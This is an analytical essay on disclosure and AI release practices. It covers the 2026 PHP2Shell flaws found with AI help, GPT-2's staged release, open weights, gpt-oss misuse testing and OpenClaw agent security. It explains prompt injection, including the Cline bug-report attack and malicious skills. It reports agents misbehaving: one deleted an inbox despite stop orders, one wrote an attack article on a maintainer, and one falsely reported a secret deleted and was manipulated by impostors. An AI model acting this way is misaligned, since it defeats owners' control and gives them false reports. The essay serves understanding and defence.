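Keeping flaws secret is not safe either. Bilge and Dumitraş (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, searched records from 11 million computers and identified 18 flaws that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them. The attacks had lasted 312 days on average. They usually hit few machines, but their volume grew up to 100,000-fold after disclosure. Publishing a flaw therefore helps the few targeted victims, who might otherwise stay undefended for most of a year, but it exposes everyone else who has not yet patched. It is the better choice when most people can patch within days, but the case for it weakens when patching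 takes months.

### From months to hours

Attackers have become much faster since these studies. The security company Mandiant found that the average time from a patch to the first known exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. VulnCheck, which tracks exploited flaws, reported that 32 per cent of the flaws it added to its list in the first half of 2025 had been exploited on or before the day they were published, up from 24 per cent in 2024. These figures exclude the large majority of flaws, which nobody is known to have exploited, so they measure the speed of attacks and not their likelihood.

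Some cases from 2026 show how little time defenders now have. On 28 April the maker of cPanel, which hosting companies use to manage customers' websites, privately told those companies about a serious flaw. A public announcement and a working exploit followed about 27 hours later. rfxn's *cpanel sessionscribe field notes week 1* (2026) calls that gap "the entire defensive window". One timestamp, if genuine, suggests that an attacker had already been using the flaw for roughly four months. *critical wordpress vulnerabilities drive active global exploitation*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes the shrinking interval between disclosure and attack as a general trend. It concerns flaws in WordPress, the website-building software, whose technical details researchers had at first withheld.

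Some defenders have become faster too. Wiz's *Exploitation in the Wild of wp2shell* reports that when the WordPress flaws became public, 25 per cent of organisations using WordPress had a vulnerable server exposed to the internet. Within 24 hours this had fallen to 10 per cent. These organisations responded far faster than the administrators Rescorla observed in 2002, although the data come from a company that sells cloud security, whose customers may be unusually attentive. Half of the organisations still had a vulnerable copy somewhere.

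Other equipment takes much longer to fix. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations had fully fixed only 54 per cent of the exploited flaws in devices at the edge of their networks, such as firewalls, and took a median of 32 days to do it.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The programming language PHP runs on about 70 per cent of websites. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws, soon nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider take over a server without a password. Krebs reported in *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (2026) that at least one of them affected every version of PHP from the previous decade.

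The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces the first signs of the flaw to 2024, when a developer fixing another problem noticed that PHP could corrupt its own memory if it ran out at the wrong moment. Nobody could show that this allowed a break-in. The security team worked out several fixes, but each risked breaking other people's software or creating new weaknesses. The team decided by consensus, could not agree, and repeatedly stopped and restarted the work. The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure".

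AI-assisted research then proved that the flaw could be exploited in practice. The Foundation had already scanned PHP with Claude Mythos, an AI model that Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began an audit under a programme run by OpenAI, and twelve days later a Calif researcher reported a working attack. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. The problem was now an emergency, and the Foundation made fixing it its top priority.

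Two groups reported the same flaw on the same day, which suggests that keeping it secret would not have protected users for long. Both were examining PHP at the same time, so the coincidence is less surprising, but attackers could use similar tools on the same code.

Coordinated disclosure was difficult because PHP's developers publish source code, which other organisations then package for users. In Barnes's (2026) interview, *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, Dusch, a security engineer at the Foundation, explains that the fix had to pass through the makers of several operating systems. The team also prepared fixes for versions it no longer supported and gave firewall companies such as Cloudflare time to write protective rules. Including more organisations could protect more users but also increased the risk of a leak.

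The secret lasted ten weeks. On the afternoon of 20 October, the flaws' reference numbers began circulating online. Chainguard, a supplier of ready-made software packages, then published corrected versions more than six hours before the agreed time. This was dangerous because attackers can find a flaw by comparing the old and new software, and Dusch said people can now do this much faster. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, still judges that the embargo "largely held" and that coordination probably prevented many break-ins. Most large hosting companies got their warning before attackers got the details.

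Many organisations took websites and services offline as a precaution, including governments in Europe and elsewhere and banks and airlines in Japan. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took supporting services down until it could patch them safely, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Patches Two Critical Flaws Found Through AI-Assisted Research* (2026). Cloudflare had protective rules in place by 3:02 a.m. UTC on the day of the release, which shielded customers who had not yet updated.

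Attackers moved quickly, but most failed. Amazon traced the first attempts to 17 October, three days before the leak, so somebody had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently. Cloudflare's chief executive counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes, and millions by the following day. Yet Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that German, Dutch and Japanese officials said they had seen none succeed. The vice-president of Germany's cyber agency had expected attackers to progress much faster.

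Early reports were unreliable. The security company Sophos reported a successful attack and then retracted the report, according to *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026). Dusch found that several exploits shown on social media worked only on specially altered copies of PHP. But a researcher at another company said that his team had built a working exploit in less than a day.

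By 29 October, the monitoring firm GreyNoise had counted at least six successful attacks, and the security company Dream had described a more serious campaign, which it attributed to a Chinese group. Greig (2026) writes in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* that the attackers began with about 19,000 firewalls visible on the internet and narrowed them to 240 in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. They broke into 24, mostly on 23 and 24 October, by combining a PHP flaw with one in the Linux operating system. On 22 of these, they only left themselves a way back in. They went further with the other two, which seemed to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government, and obtained passwords and a map of its network. Dream found traces of several AI tools, including Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code. The US government's cyber agency declined to comment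 on the report.

Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked in December whether the emergency had been real or the security industry had overreacted. The small number of known victims is not enough to tell. The flaws were hard to exploit, which would have limited the damage regardless of the response, but sites also patched quickly, used protective rules or shut down. Some intrusions may also have gone undetected. For a bank that could not patch at once, closing its website for a day was expensive but easy to reverse, whereas an intruder with its passwords might have stayed for months, so even a small chance of a break-in could justify the closure.

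In November, after the October fixes, another flaw in PHP reopened a similar route of attack, according to *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026). The Foundation was also receiving far more reports than before because of AI, and since July it had worked through more than 100 that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. PHP also runs inside firewalls and other devices that their makers no longer update. Owners can protect themselves only by replacing these devices or taking them off the network.

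## GPT-2 in 2019 and how language models have been released since

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit research laboratory in San Francisco, announced a language model called GPT-2 and said it would not publish the full version. The laboratory called the decision an experiment in responsible disclosure, and pointed to long debates in cybersecurity and biotechnology about when to publish something that people could misuse.

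OpenAI had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what a model produces. Given an opening sentence, it could continue in the same style for a page or more. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), about half of the model's attempts on familiar topics such as Brexit were reasonable, but it also repeated itself and sometimes described fires burning under water.

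OpenAI published a technical paper, some code for generating text and a version of GPT-2 with 8 per cent as many parameters as the full model. It kept back the larger versions, the training code and the training data. It feared that people would use the full model to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", such as misleading news articles, spam and messages impersonating real people. It also admitted that other groups could build the same model and that it was not sure its decision was right. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) says the aim was to allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

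### Four sizes in nine months

The February announcement gave no timetable for releasing the full model, and OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. As MIT Technology Review reported, OpenAI changed its position in May, when it published a second version and began calling the process "staged release".

| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model |
|---|---:|---:|
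| February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% |

From May, OpenAI also shared the two largest versions with selected research partners before publishing them, so it staged the release by user as well as by model size.

OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reports that in a Cornell University study, 72 per cent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked out the better samples, as a propagandist would, so the figure reflects human selection as well as the model's writing. The Cornell researchers later had readers rate the credibility of text from different versions out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI gave the small difference between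 the last two as a reason to publish the full model.

Staged release was working as intended here, but the score measured only how believable a text was. OpenAI had mainly worried about how much text a model could produce. A model that writes no better than a human propagandist could still be dangerous if it writes thousands of times as much.

A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies gave GPT-2 extra training on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist extremist writing. The resulting models could produce propaganda for each ideology. This showed that extremists could use GPT-2 this way, but not that any of them wanted to.

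The work on detection was discouraging. OpenAI built a program that recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but considered this too low to use the program alone. Suppose a machine wrote 100 of 10,000 articles and a detector classifies 95 per cent of both kinds correctly. It would flag 95 of the machine's articles but also 495 of the 9,900 written by people, so about five in six of the flagged articles would be genuine. OpenAI thought a useful system would need an accuracy of at least 99.9 per cent, at which the detector in this example would wrongly flag only about ten articles. Further training of the language model made its text even harder to detect.

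OpenAI chose its own partners, which gave it some influence over what the public learned. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* recommends that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access, because testers who depend on a company for access may worry about losing it if they publish unflattering results.

### What "no strong evidence of misuse" proves

OpenAI also watched public online forums. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), its full report on the process, describes some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly among people with little technical understanding. OpenAI suspected that news coverage of its warning had prompted the talk, which had died down by May. In November, OpenAI announced it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

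How much OpenAI's failure to find misuse proves depends on how likely it was to notice any. Suppose misuse had seemed 50 per cent likely beforehand. If the monitoring had a 90 per cent chance of catching it, finding nothing lowers the probability to 9 per cent. If the monitoring had only a 10 per cent chance, the probability falls to 47 per cent. Watching public forums might reveal amateurs and spammers, but a government running a secret propaganda campaign would not discuss it there. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats.

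Machine-written text could escape notice. In late October 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme and submitted them through a government website. They made up more than half of the comments on the proposal. Weiss was doing research and later withdrew the comments, but someone with worse intentions could have done the same. About a week later, OpenAI said it had seen no instances of misuse.

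Anyone has been able to download the full GPT-2 model since November 2019, and no major propaganda campaign that relied on it has come to light. The danger from this model was therefore probably small. OpenAI could not have known that in February 2019, though, and a weak model's good record is little evidence of how safe a much stronger one would be.

### Hype, openness and replication

Many AI researchers were hostile from the start. According to *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation about Publication Norms in the AI Research Community*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, they accused OpenAI of seeking publicity and of making its results harder to check, while people who worked on AI policy mostly approved. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that every new human could also generate fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies (The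 Next Web's *Who’s afraid of OpenAI’s big bad text generator*). OpenAI had also given some journalists a demonstration while academics had to wait.

Outsiders cannot settle what OpenAI's motives were. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, agreed with the critics that the model was no real technical leap, but he thought they missed the point. He had been warning about the misuse of language models for some time, and few people outside the field took the problem seriously until OpenAI showed them what one could do.

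Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, made the most developed case for openness in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. People who know about Photoshop are harder to fool with a doctored picture, while knowing about a bomb does not protect anyone from it. He therefore saw showing everyone how easy fake text is to make as the best protection against it. A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, objected that fake media had never been so easy to generate and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

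Zhang's argument also doesn't cover spam, which does harm even when nobody believes it. But his position was closer to OpenAI's than his title suggests. He accepted that a short delay might be wise for an especially dangerous deceptive technology, if the developer committed to a release date in advance. OpenAI set no date at the start, and its delay lasted nearly nine months.

The most practical objection was that others would soon build the same model. Howard estimated in February that copying GPT-2 would cost about $100,000 and take at least a couple of months. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had copied the model. Later that month, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues published a full-sized copy in *OpenGPT-2*. Two master's students at Brown University with no previous experience of language models had built it with about $50,000 worth of computing.

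OpenAI's delay therefore kept a model of this size from the public for about six months, and the remaining wait of more than two months gave very little protection. The delay was also less effective against well-funded abusers. A spammer might not spend $50,000 on an experiment, but a government planning to interfere in an election easily could, and Howard considered a foreign government the most likely serious abuser.

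However, several developers who could have undercut OpenAI's staged release chose not to. The AI company Hugging Face held back a large model, as did a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, announced that he would publish his own copy of GPT-2 in defiance of OpenAI, then changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. In *Addendum*, he conceded that his copy would have had less impact than the original, but thought that publishing it would still undermine his message.

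By November larger models than GPT-2 were already public, as OpenAI acknowledged. It said it had kept to its plan in order to give other developers "a test case of a full staged release process". Rehearsing on a fairly harmless model makes sense if later ones will be more dangerous, because mistakes are likely to do little harm. But a rehearsal is useful only if somebody later follows the procedure, and OpenAI released its next model in a completely different way.

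### Renting access instead of publishing the model

GPT-3, announced in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI offered access through an API, a service that lets a customer's program send text to OpenAI's computers and receive the model's reply. It did not publish any version for download, so customers never had a copy of the model. Access began as a free two-month trial for selected users. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) noted that OpenAI had once withheld its text generator for fear of misuse and now wanted to sell the technology.

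One reason OpenAI gave for selling access through an API was that the revenue would help pay for its research. Another was control over how the model was used. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* quotes OpenAI's promise to cut off customers who used the model for harassment, spam, radicalisation or fake grassroots campaigns. OpenAI also said that it felt "inherently safer" to widen access gradually than to publish a model and be unable to adjust access later. The API did give OpenAI control over access, but it served both safety and profit, so the decision doesn't show which mattered more.

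The meaning of "staged release" changed as a result. In 2019 it meant publishing weaker versions before stronger ones. For models behind an API, it came to mean giving the same model to more people over time, or adding functions later. Anthropic and OpenAI returned to this approach in 2026 for models with strong hacking abilities.

### ChatGPT and iterative deployment

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public for free on 30 November 2022, and a million people signed up within five days. The company calls its approach "iterative deployment". *How we think about safety and alignment*, which OpenAI published in March 2025, argues that AI improves in many small steps, so the way to make the next system safe is to learn from how people use the current one. It also argues that public use reveals forms of misuse that no laboratory would think of and gives society time to adjust.

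Staged release and iterative deployment expose different people to a new model's risks. In a staged release, a few people try a model before everyone else gets it. Under iterative deployment, a company may offer each new model to everyone at once, and what it learns mainly benefits users of the next model. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called this "reckless experimenting on the public" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). OpenAI says it may make exceptions for more dangerous models by limiting them to trusted users or controlled settings.

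The same OpenAI post attributes the company's "outsized caution" with GPT-2, a weak model, to a mistaken expectation that AI would become powerful in a single leap. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research, replied that none of the caution rested on that assumption. He said that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in steps and shared lessons at each one, in line with iterative deployment. The 2019 announcement supports his account of the motive, since it discusses fake news and spam and never mentions a sudden leap. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI had planned a stepwise release, because the company adopted that approach three months later.

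Brundage's larger worry was that if a company remembers GPT-2 as a false alarm, it may start to demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it delays anything. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, adds that a developer who reacts only to harm already observed will react too late if the technology is improving exponentially. Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and each changes little. Experience with one model is much less useful if the next can do something entirely new.

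### Bing, February 2023

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited group for testing and started a waiting list, which more than a million people joined within two days. The chatbot ran on an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI did not release under that name until March.

Within days, users had extracted the chatbot's confidential instructions and received insults and threats from it. During a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose of the *New York Times*, it told him it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft said that conversations of 15 or more questions could confuse the model or draw it into a tone the company had not intended. On 17 February it limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 per day, then relaxed the limits as it made improvements.

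The episode can support either side. Microsoft found the fault and contained it in ten days, and nobody is known to have been seriously harmed. The company could act that quickly because the model ran on its own servers. But its staff would probably have found the problem before the launch if they had held a few dozen long conversations with the chatbot. A user of an earlier test version had already complained about the chatbot's rude replies in a November 2022 post on Microsoft's own support forum.

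### Levels of access

A developer can choose among many levels of access between keeping a model secret and publishing everything about it.

| Level of access | What other people receive | What the maker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | nothing | everything |
| Hosted chatbot | conversations on the maker's website | monitor use, add filters, withdraw the model |
| API | use of the model in their own products | the same, and cut off individual customers |
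| Weights for approved recipients | a complete copy under a licence | choose the recipients and sue those who break the licence |
| Open weights | a complete copy for anyone | publish a new version |
| Fully open | the weights, training data and code | publish a new version |

The most important boundary in the table is between API access and public weights. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, explains that a developer who provides a model only through an API can update filters, watch for abuse or shut the model down. Once the weights are public, the developer can't do any of these things with the copies.

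This is partly because a model's weights are a file of numbers, while a company's filters and monitoring are usually separate programs that run on its servers. Someone with their own copy of the weights can run the model without them. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does change the weights, but a user can often undo it with a modest amount of further training. The maker can't solve the problem with a patch either. The owner of a vulnerable web server usually wants the corrected version, but someone using a model to plan a crime will keep the old one.

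Open weights also have large benefits. Researchers can examine and modify the model, companies can run it without sending private data to anyone, and power over the technology does not rest with a few firms.

Some developers have tried to get part of this benefit by giving weights only to approved people. On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models for researchers who applied for access. By 3 March, someone had posted a link to a copy on the forum 4chan. Within two weeks, a programmer had got the smallest version running on a laptop, and a Stanford team had turned it into a ChatGPT-style assistant for less than $600. Meta asked websites to remove the files but could not retrieve them. In 2022, the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion had planned to offer it online before publishing the weights, but they leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of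 Generative AI Release* (2023).

Such leaks are hard to prevent because a single recipient is enough. If 1,000 people receive a copy and each has a 1 in 200 chance of leaking it, the chance that nobody does is less than 1 per cent (0.995 to the power 1,000). Restricted access is much more reliable when approved users run the model on the maker's servers instead of receiving a copy. The LLaMA leak is not known to have caused a catastrophe, and in July 2023 Meta published the weights of that model's successor for almost anyone to use.

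### Testing gpt-oss before publication

In April 2025 OpenAI announced its first open language model since GPT-2. Its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said that customers wanted models they could adapt and run on their own machines (quoted in Willison, 2025). That July the company postponed the release for more safety tests, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that nobody can pull weights back once they are out. OpenAI published two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August.

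OpenAI tried to find the worst that an attacker could do with gpt-oss-120b, the larger gpt-oss model, rather than releasing the models gradually by size as it had with GPT-2 in 2019. Its researchers trained the larger model further to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared it with other models. It performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its threshold for high risk. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological abilities available in open models but did not substantially advance them.

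Zhang reports that on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of o3, and that the Chinese open models DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 did about as well. The best models scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. A good score on such a test makes it hard to argue that a model is safe because it knows too little, though it does not mean that a novice could make a weapon with the model's help.

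OpenAI's comparison with other open models measures what researchers call marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already get elsewhere. This is a sensible way to judge one release, since withholding a model achieves little if people can download an equally capable one for free. But it works badly for a long series of releases. If ten developers in turn publish a model slightly more dangerous than the last, each can truthfully report a small increase, although the total may be large.

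Training a model for misuse before publishing it is a much more demanding test than anything OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019, but it shows only what one team managed with the methods of the time. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning whom Zhang quotes, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". A company that offers a model through an API can restrict a dangerous ability the day it discovers it, but the weights of gpt-oss were published, so the tests had to cover every method that anyone might later use on them.

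## OpenClaw, 2026: a personal AI agent adopted before it was secured

In early 2026, OpenClaw brought AI agents, which can carry out tasks as well as answer questions, to a mass audience. The free software, by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger, runs on the user's own computer, relies on a language model such as Anthropic's Claude, and receives instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp.

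OpenClaw is most useful when it has complete access to its owner's digital life, according to Krebs on Security (2026). It can then manage an inbox and calendar, run programs and browse the web. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, reports that when OpenClaw runs on a personal computer, it can by default reach every file, password and service on the machine. It also checks every half hour for anything that needs attention, without waiting for a request. Shea-Blymyer, a researcher, told Fortune (2026) that the basic tension in such systems is that more access makes them both more interesting and more dangerous.

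### Prompt injection

This access is more dangerous because people other than the owner can get the agent to obey them. In a *prompt injection*, someone places text where an agent will read it, such as in an email, a web page or a shared document, and the agent mistakes it for instructions from its user. TechRadar's *Here are the OpenClaw security risks you should know about* points out that OpenClaw reads all three as part of its normal work.

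Ordinary software has better defences against this kind of trick. Many of the most damaging software flaws let an attacker pass off data as instructions, and Sophos notes that engineers have become good at keeping the two apart. A language model receives its owner's request and a stranger's email as the same kind of text, and Sophos doubts whether anyone can fully solve the problem. Stronger models resist more attempts, but attackers can easily repeat them. If someone sends a hostile email to 100,000 agents and it works on one in 1,000, the sender controls 100 agents.

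In June 2025, five months before OpenClaw's release, the programmer Simon Willison warned that an attacker can steal private data from any agent that combines three things: access to that data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send information out. A typical OpenClaw installation had all three. Removing any one of them blocks the theft. An agent that can read email but cannot send anything out cannot post its owner's passwords to a stranger, though it might still delete files.

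MITRE (2026), an American non-profit research organisation, mapped attacks on OpenClaw in February and found prompt injection among the most common techniques. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) cites a test of 47 attack scenarios in which OpenClaw's default defences succeeded only 17 per cent of the time on average.

Cline is an AI programming assistant whose developers used an AI model to sort incoming bug reports. On 28 January 2026 an attacker filed a report with an instruction for the model hidden in its title, then used further weaknesses to get malicious code into an official Cline update. According to Krebs on Security, thousands of computers ended up with a copy of OpenClaw that had full access and was installed without their owners' consent.

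### A weekend project with 250,000 stars

Steinberger released the first version in November 2025 as a weekend project, and it attracted modest attention for two months. In late January 2026 he renamed it twice within days, the first time because Anthropic raised a trademark complaint about the name Clawdbot. Interest rose sharply at the same time. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the project gained 60,000 stars in four days on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and bookmark projects with stars. By 3 March it had more than 250,000 and had overtaken React, a programming library that had collected its stars over ten years.

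Use of OpenClaw was growing along with the interest measured by its stars. *Agents Unleashed* reports that people installed it millions of times, and that Mac Minis sold out as hobbyists bought separate machines for their agents. In March a second wave of enthusiasm followed in China, where the authorities restricted OpenClaw at state agencies and banks while some local governments tried to build an industry around it.

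Steinberger was open about the risks. His January announcement, quoted in *OpenClaw (Formerly Moltbot)* (2026), reminded users that prompt injection was "still an industry-wide unsolved problem". One of the project's maintainers wrote that OpenClaw was "far too dangerous" for anyone who could not use a command line. Early users were therefore better informed than the first X-ray operators. But Li, Shu and colleagues argue that OpenClaw spread because people without technical skills could install it and talk to it in a familiar app, and those people were the least able to judge the warnings.

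### A malicious link and exposed installations

OpenClaw has a control page that its owner opens in a web browser. In early versions, a link could make this page connect to an outside address and send it the token that proved the owner's identity. One click on a malicious link could therefore give an attacker control of the whole installation. Keeping OpenClaw off the public internet did not prevent this, because the owner's browser made the connection.

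The project fixed this flaw at the end of January, a few days before the flaw became public on 3 February. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* reported no confirmed widespread exploitation. But as with the Windows worms, the fix protected only people who installed it. According to Securonix, the security company SecurityScorecard found that 78 per cent of the installations it could see on the internet were running older versions.

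Those installations were visible because their owners had left the control page open to the internet, often without knowing it. OpenClaw did not ask for a password when a connection came from the same computer. Kaspersky's *Don't get pinched* explains that when owners put another server in front of OpenClaw and set it up wrongly, every outside connection seemed to come from the same computer. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, found hundreds of open control pages in a quick search. He could read passwords and months of private messages, and run commands with full control of the machine.

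Estimates of how many installations were exposed vary by date and method. Adversa AI reports that Censys, a company that scans the internet, saw the number rise from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 in less than a week. CyberDesserts' *OpenClaw Security Risks* (2026) gives 135,000 for February and 63,070 live installations for March, the latter also from Censys data. Totals as high as 500,000 have also circulated. These figures may be compatible, because use was changing quickly and counts that include machines no longer running will be higher.

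An exposed installation is one that a stranger can reach. It may still require a password, and nobody may have tried to break in. O'Reilly proved that some were completely open, but all these totals are of machines at risk, not break-ins.

### Add-ons that stole passwords

Criminals quickly exploited ClawHub, the public registry where people share add-ons for OpenClaw. These add-ons, called skills, are mainly written instructions for the agent, sometimes with programs attached. Anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish one.

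Tom's Hardware's *Malicious OpenClaw ‘skill’ targets crypto users on ClawHub* describes the first 14 known malicious add-ons, which appeared between 27 and 29 January and posed as cryptocurrency tools. By 1 February researchers had found more than 230, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026). Convincing instructions led victims to install software that stole their passwords. Paubox writes that a researcher named McCarty contacted the OpenClaw team several times, but Steinberger reportedly said he was too busy to address the problem.

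Several groups then counted the malicious add-ons and reached very different totals. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures from the security company Koi and from the registry itself. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures from two other security companies, Snyk and Antiy.

| Who counted | When | Malicious add-ons | Share of add-ons checked |
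|---|---|---:|---:|
| Koi, first audit | early 2026 | 341 of 2,857 | 12% |
| Koi, updated | later, as the registry grew | 824 | – |
| Snyk | early 2026 | 76 of 3,984 | 1.9% |
| Antiy | February 2026 | 1,184 | – |
| OpenClaw's registry | 31 May 2026 | 206 of 67,453 | 0.3% |

The figures differ partly because the registry was growing fast and partly because the definitions varied. Snyk counted only confirmed malicious content. The registry's own figure covers add-ons still public in May and relies on an automatic check, which labelled another 25,504 add-ons "suspicious".

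A handful of people can also publish a large number of add-ons. Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious add-ons from public sources and found that two accounts had published 81 per cent of them. Most belonged to a single campaign to steal cryptocurrency.

Measuring the harm would require knowing how many people installed these add-ons and how much they lost. The nearest figure covers the wider market, since many other agents now use the same type of add-on. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign in July 2026 that reached more than 1.7 million installations and collected login keys from programmers' computers. One person may account for several installations, so the number of victims was probably lower.

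Li, Wu and colleagues also point out that a safer design came before OpenClaw. From 2023, OpenAI let outside companies write plugins for ChatGPT. Each plugin ran on its provider's computers, could perform only the actions it had declared, and was reviewed before publication. But plugins were hard to write and few people used them, so OpenAI shut the system down in April 2024. Anyone who can write plain-language instructions can make an OpenClaw skill, which helps explain both OpenClaw's success and its abuse.

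### Moltbook and the deleted inbox

Moltbook is a discussion site for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, had an OpenClaw agent build it and said he wrote none of the code. More than 1.5 million agents registered in less than a week. At the start of February, 404 Media reported that the site's database was exposed and that anyone could use it to take control of any agent there. The report did not show that anyone had done so. Owners who had carefully secured their home computers were still at risk if their agents had joined the site.

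Some damage occurred without an attacker. In late February Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's "superintelligence" laboratory, told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting the messages in her inbox without confirming and continued while she ordered it to stop. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. Her instruction failed because it was only more text for the model to process. A separate program that blocked deletions until she pressed a button would have worked whatever the model did.

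OpenClaw's documentation includes a milder case, which Business Today (2026) retells. A user casually asked an agent to list the files in a home directory, and it posted the whole list in a group chat.

OpenClaw agents could also harm people who had never used them. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the widely used charting tool Matplotlib, rejected code from an agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent then published an article attacking him, according to The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email*. Shambaugh reported on his blog that the agent's operator later came forward, but only anonymously.

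### Agents of Chaos

In February 2026 Shapira and colleagues tested how OpenClaw agents behave when strangers can talk to them. They set up six agents on separate virtual machines and gave each one an email account and access to group chats. Four used Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to manipulate the agents.

One researcher gave an agent called Ash a made-up password and asked it to keep the secret. Later the researcher pressed Ash to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it wiped its own email program and reported that the problem was solved, although the message was still on the mail server. A false report of success is especially harmful because it gives the owner little reason to check.

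Another agent, Jarvis, refused to give a stranger the social security number contained in an email. When the same person asked for the whole email, Jarvis forwarded it with the number included. In a different test, Ash detected when someone in a chat adopted its owner's name, but it accepted the same false name in a new private channel. The impostor then got Ash to delete its stored memory and settings and hand over administrator rights.

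The agents also withstood several attacks, including some that hid instructions in images and others that used messages imitating system commands. Shapira and colleagues were looking for single examples that prove a weakness exists, so the study cannot show how often agents fail. Twenty experts trying to cause trouble will find far more such examples than an ordinary owner would encounter in two weeks.

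Steinberger objected to the study in a post on OpenClaw's website, *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*. He wrote that the researchers had disabled the guardrails, given the agents broad powers and used no sandbox (a sealed-off area that limits what a program can reach), then described the results as if every user had this setup. He had designed OpenClaw for one trusted person per agent, and anyone else who can message an agent shares its powers. The paper acknowledges that its setup departed from the default settings and OpenClaw's security advice.

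His objection explains some of the failures but not all of them. The *Security trust model* page of OpenClaw's documentation states that by default the agent runs commands on its owner's computer without asking for approval. Sandboxing is also off by default. The experiment was safer than ordinary use in one respect, because each agent had its own machine with none of its owner's personal files on it. The rule of one trusted person per agent is also hard to keep once an agent reads email, since anyone who knows the address can write to it.

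### The registry after the boom

In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) studied ClawHub after the boom. The registry nearly doubled from 33,399 add-ons in March to 65,175 in June, and authors had created 63 per cent of the June listings in March and April. New listings then fell sharply.

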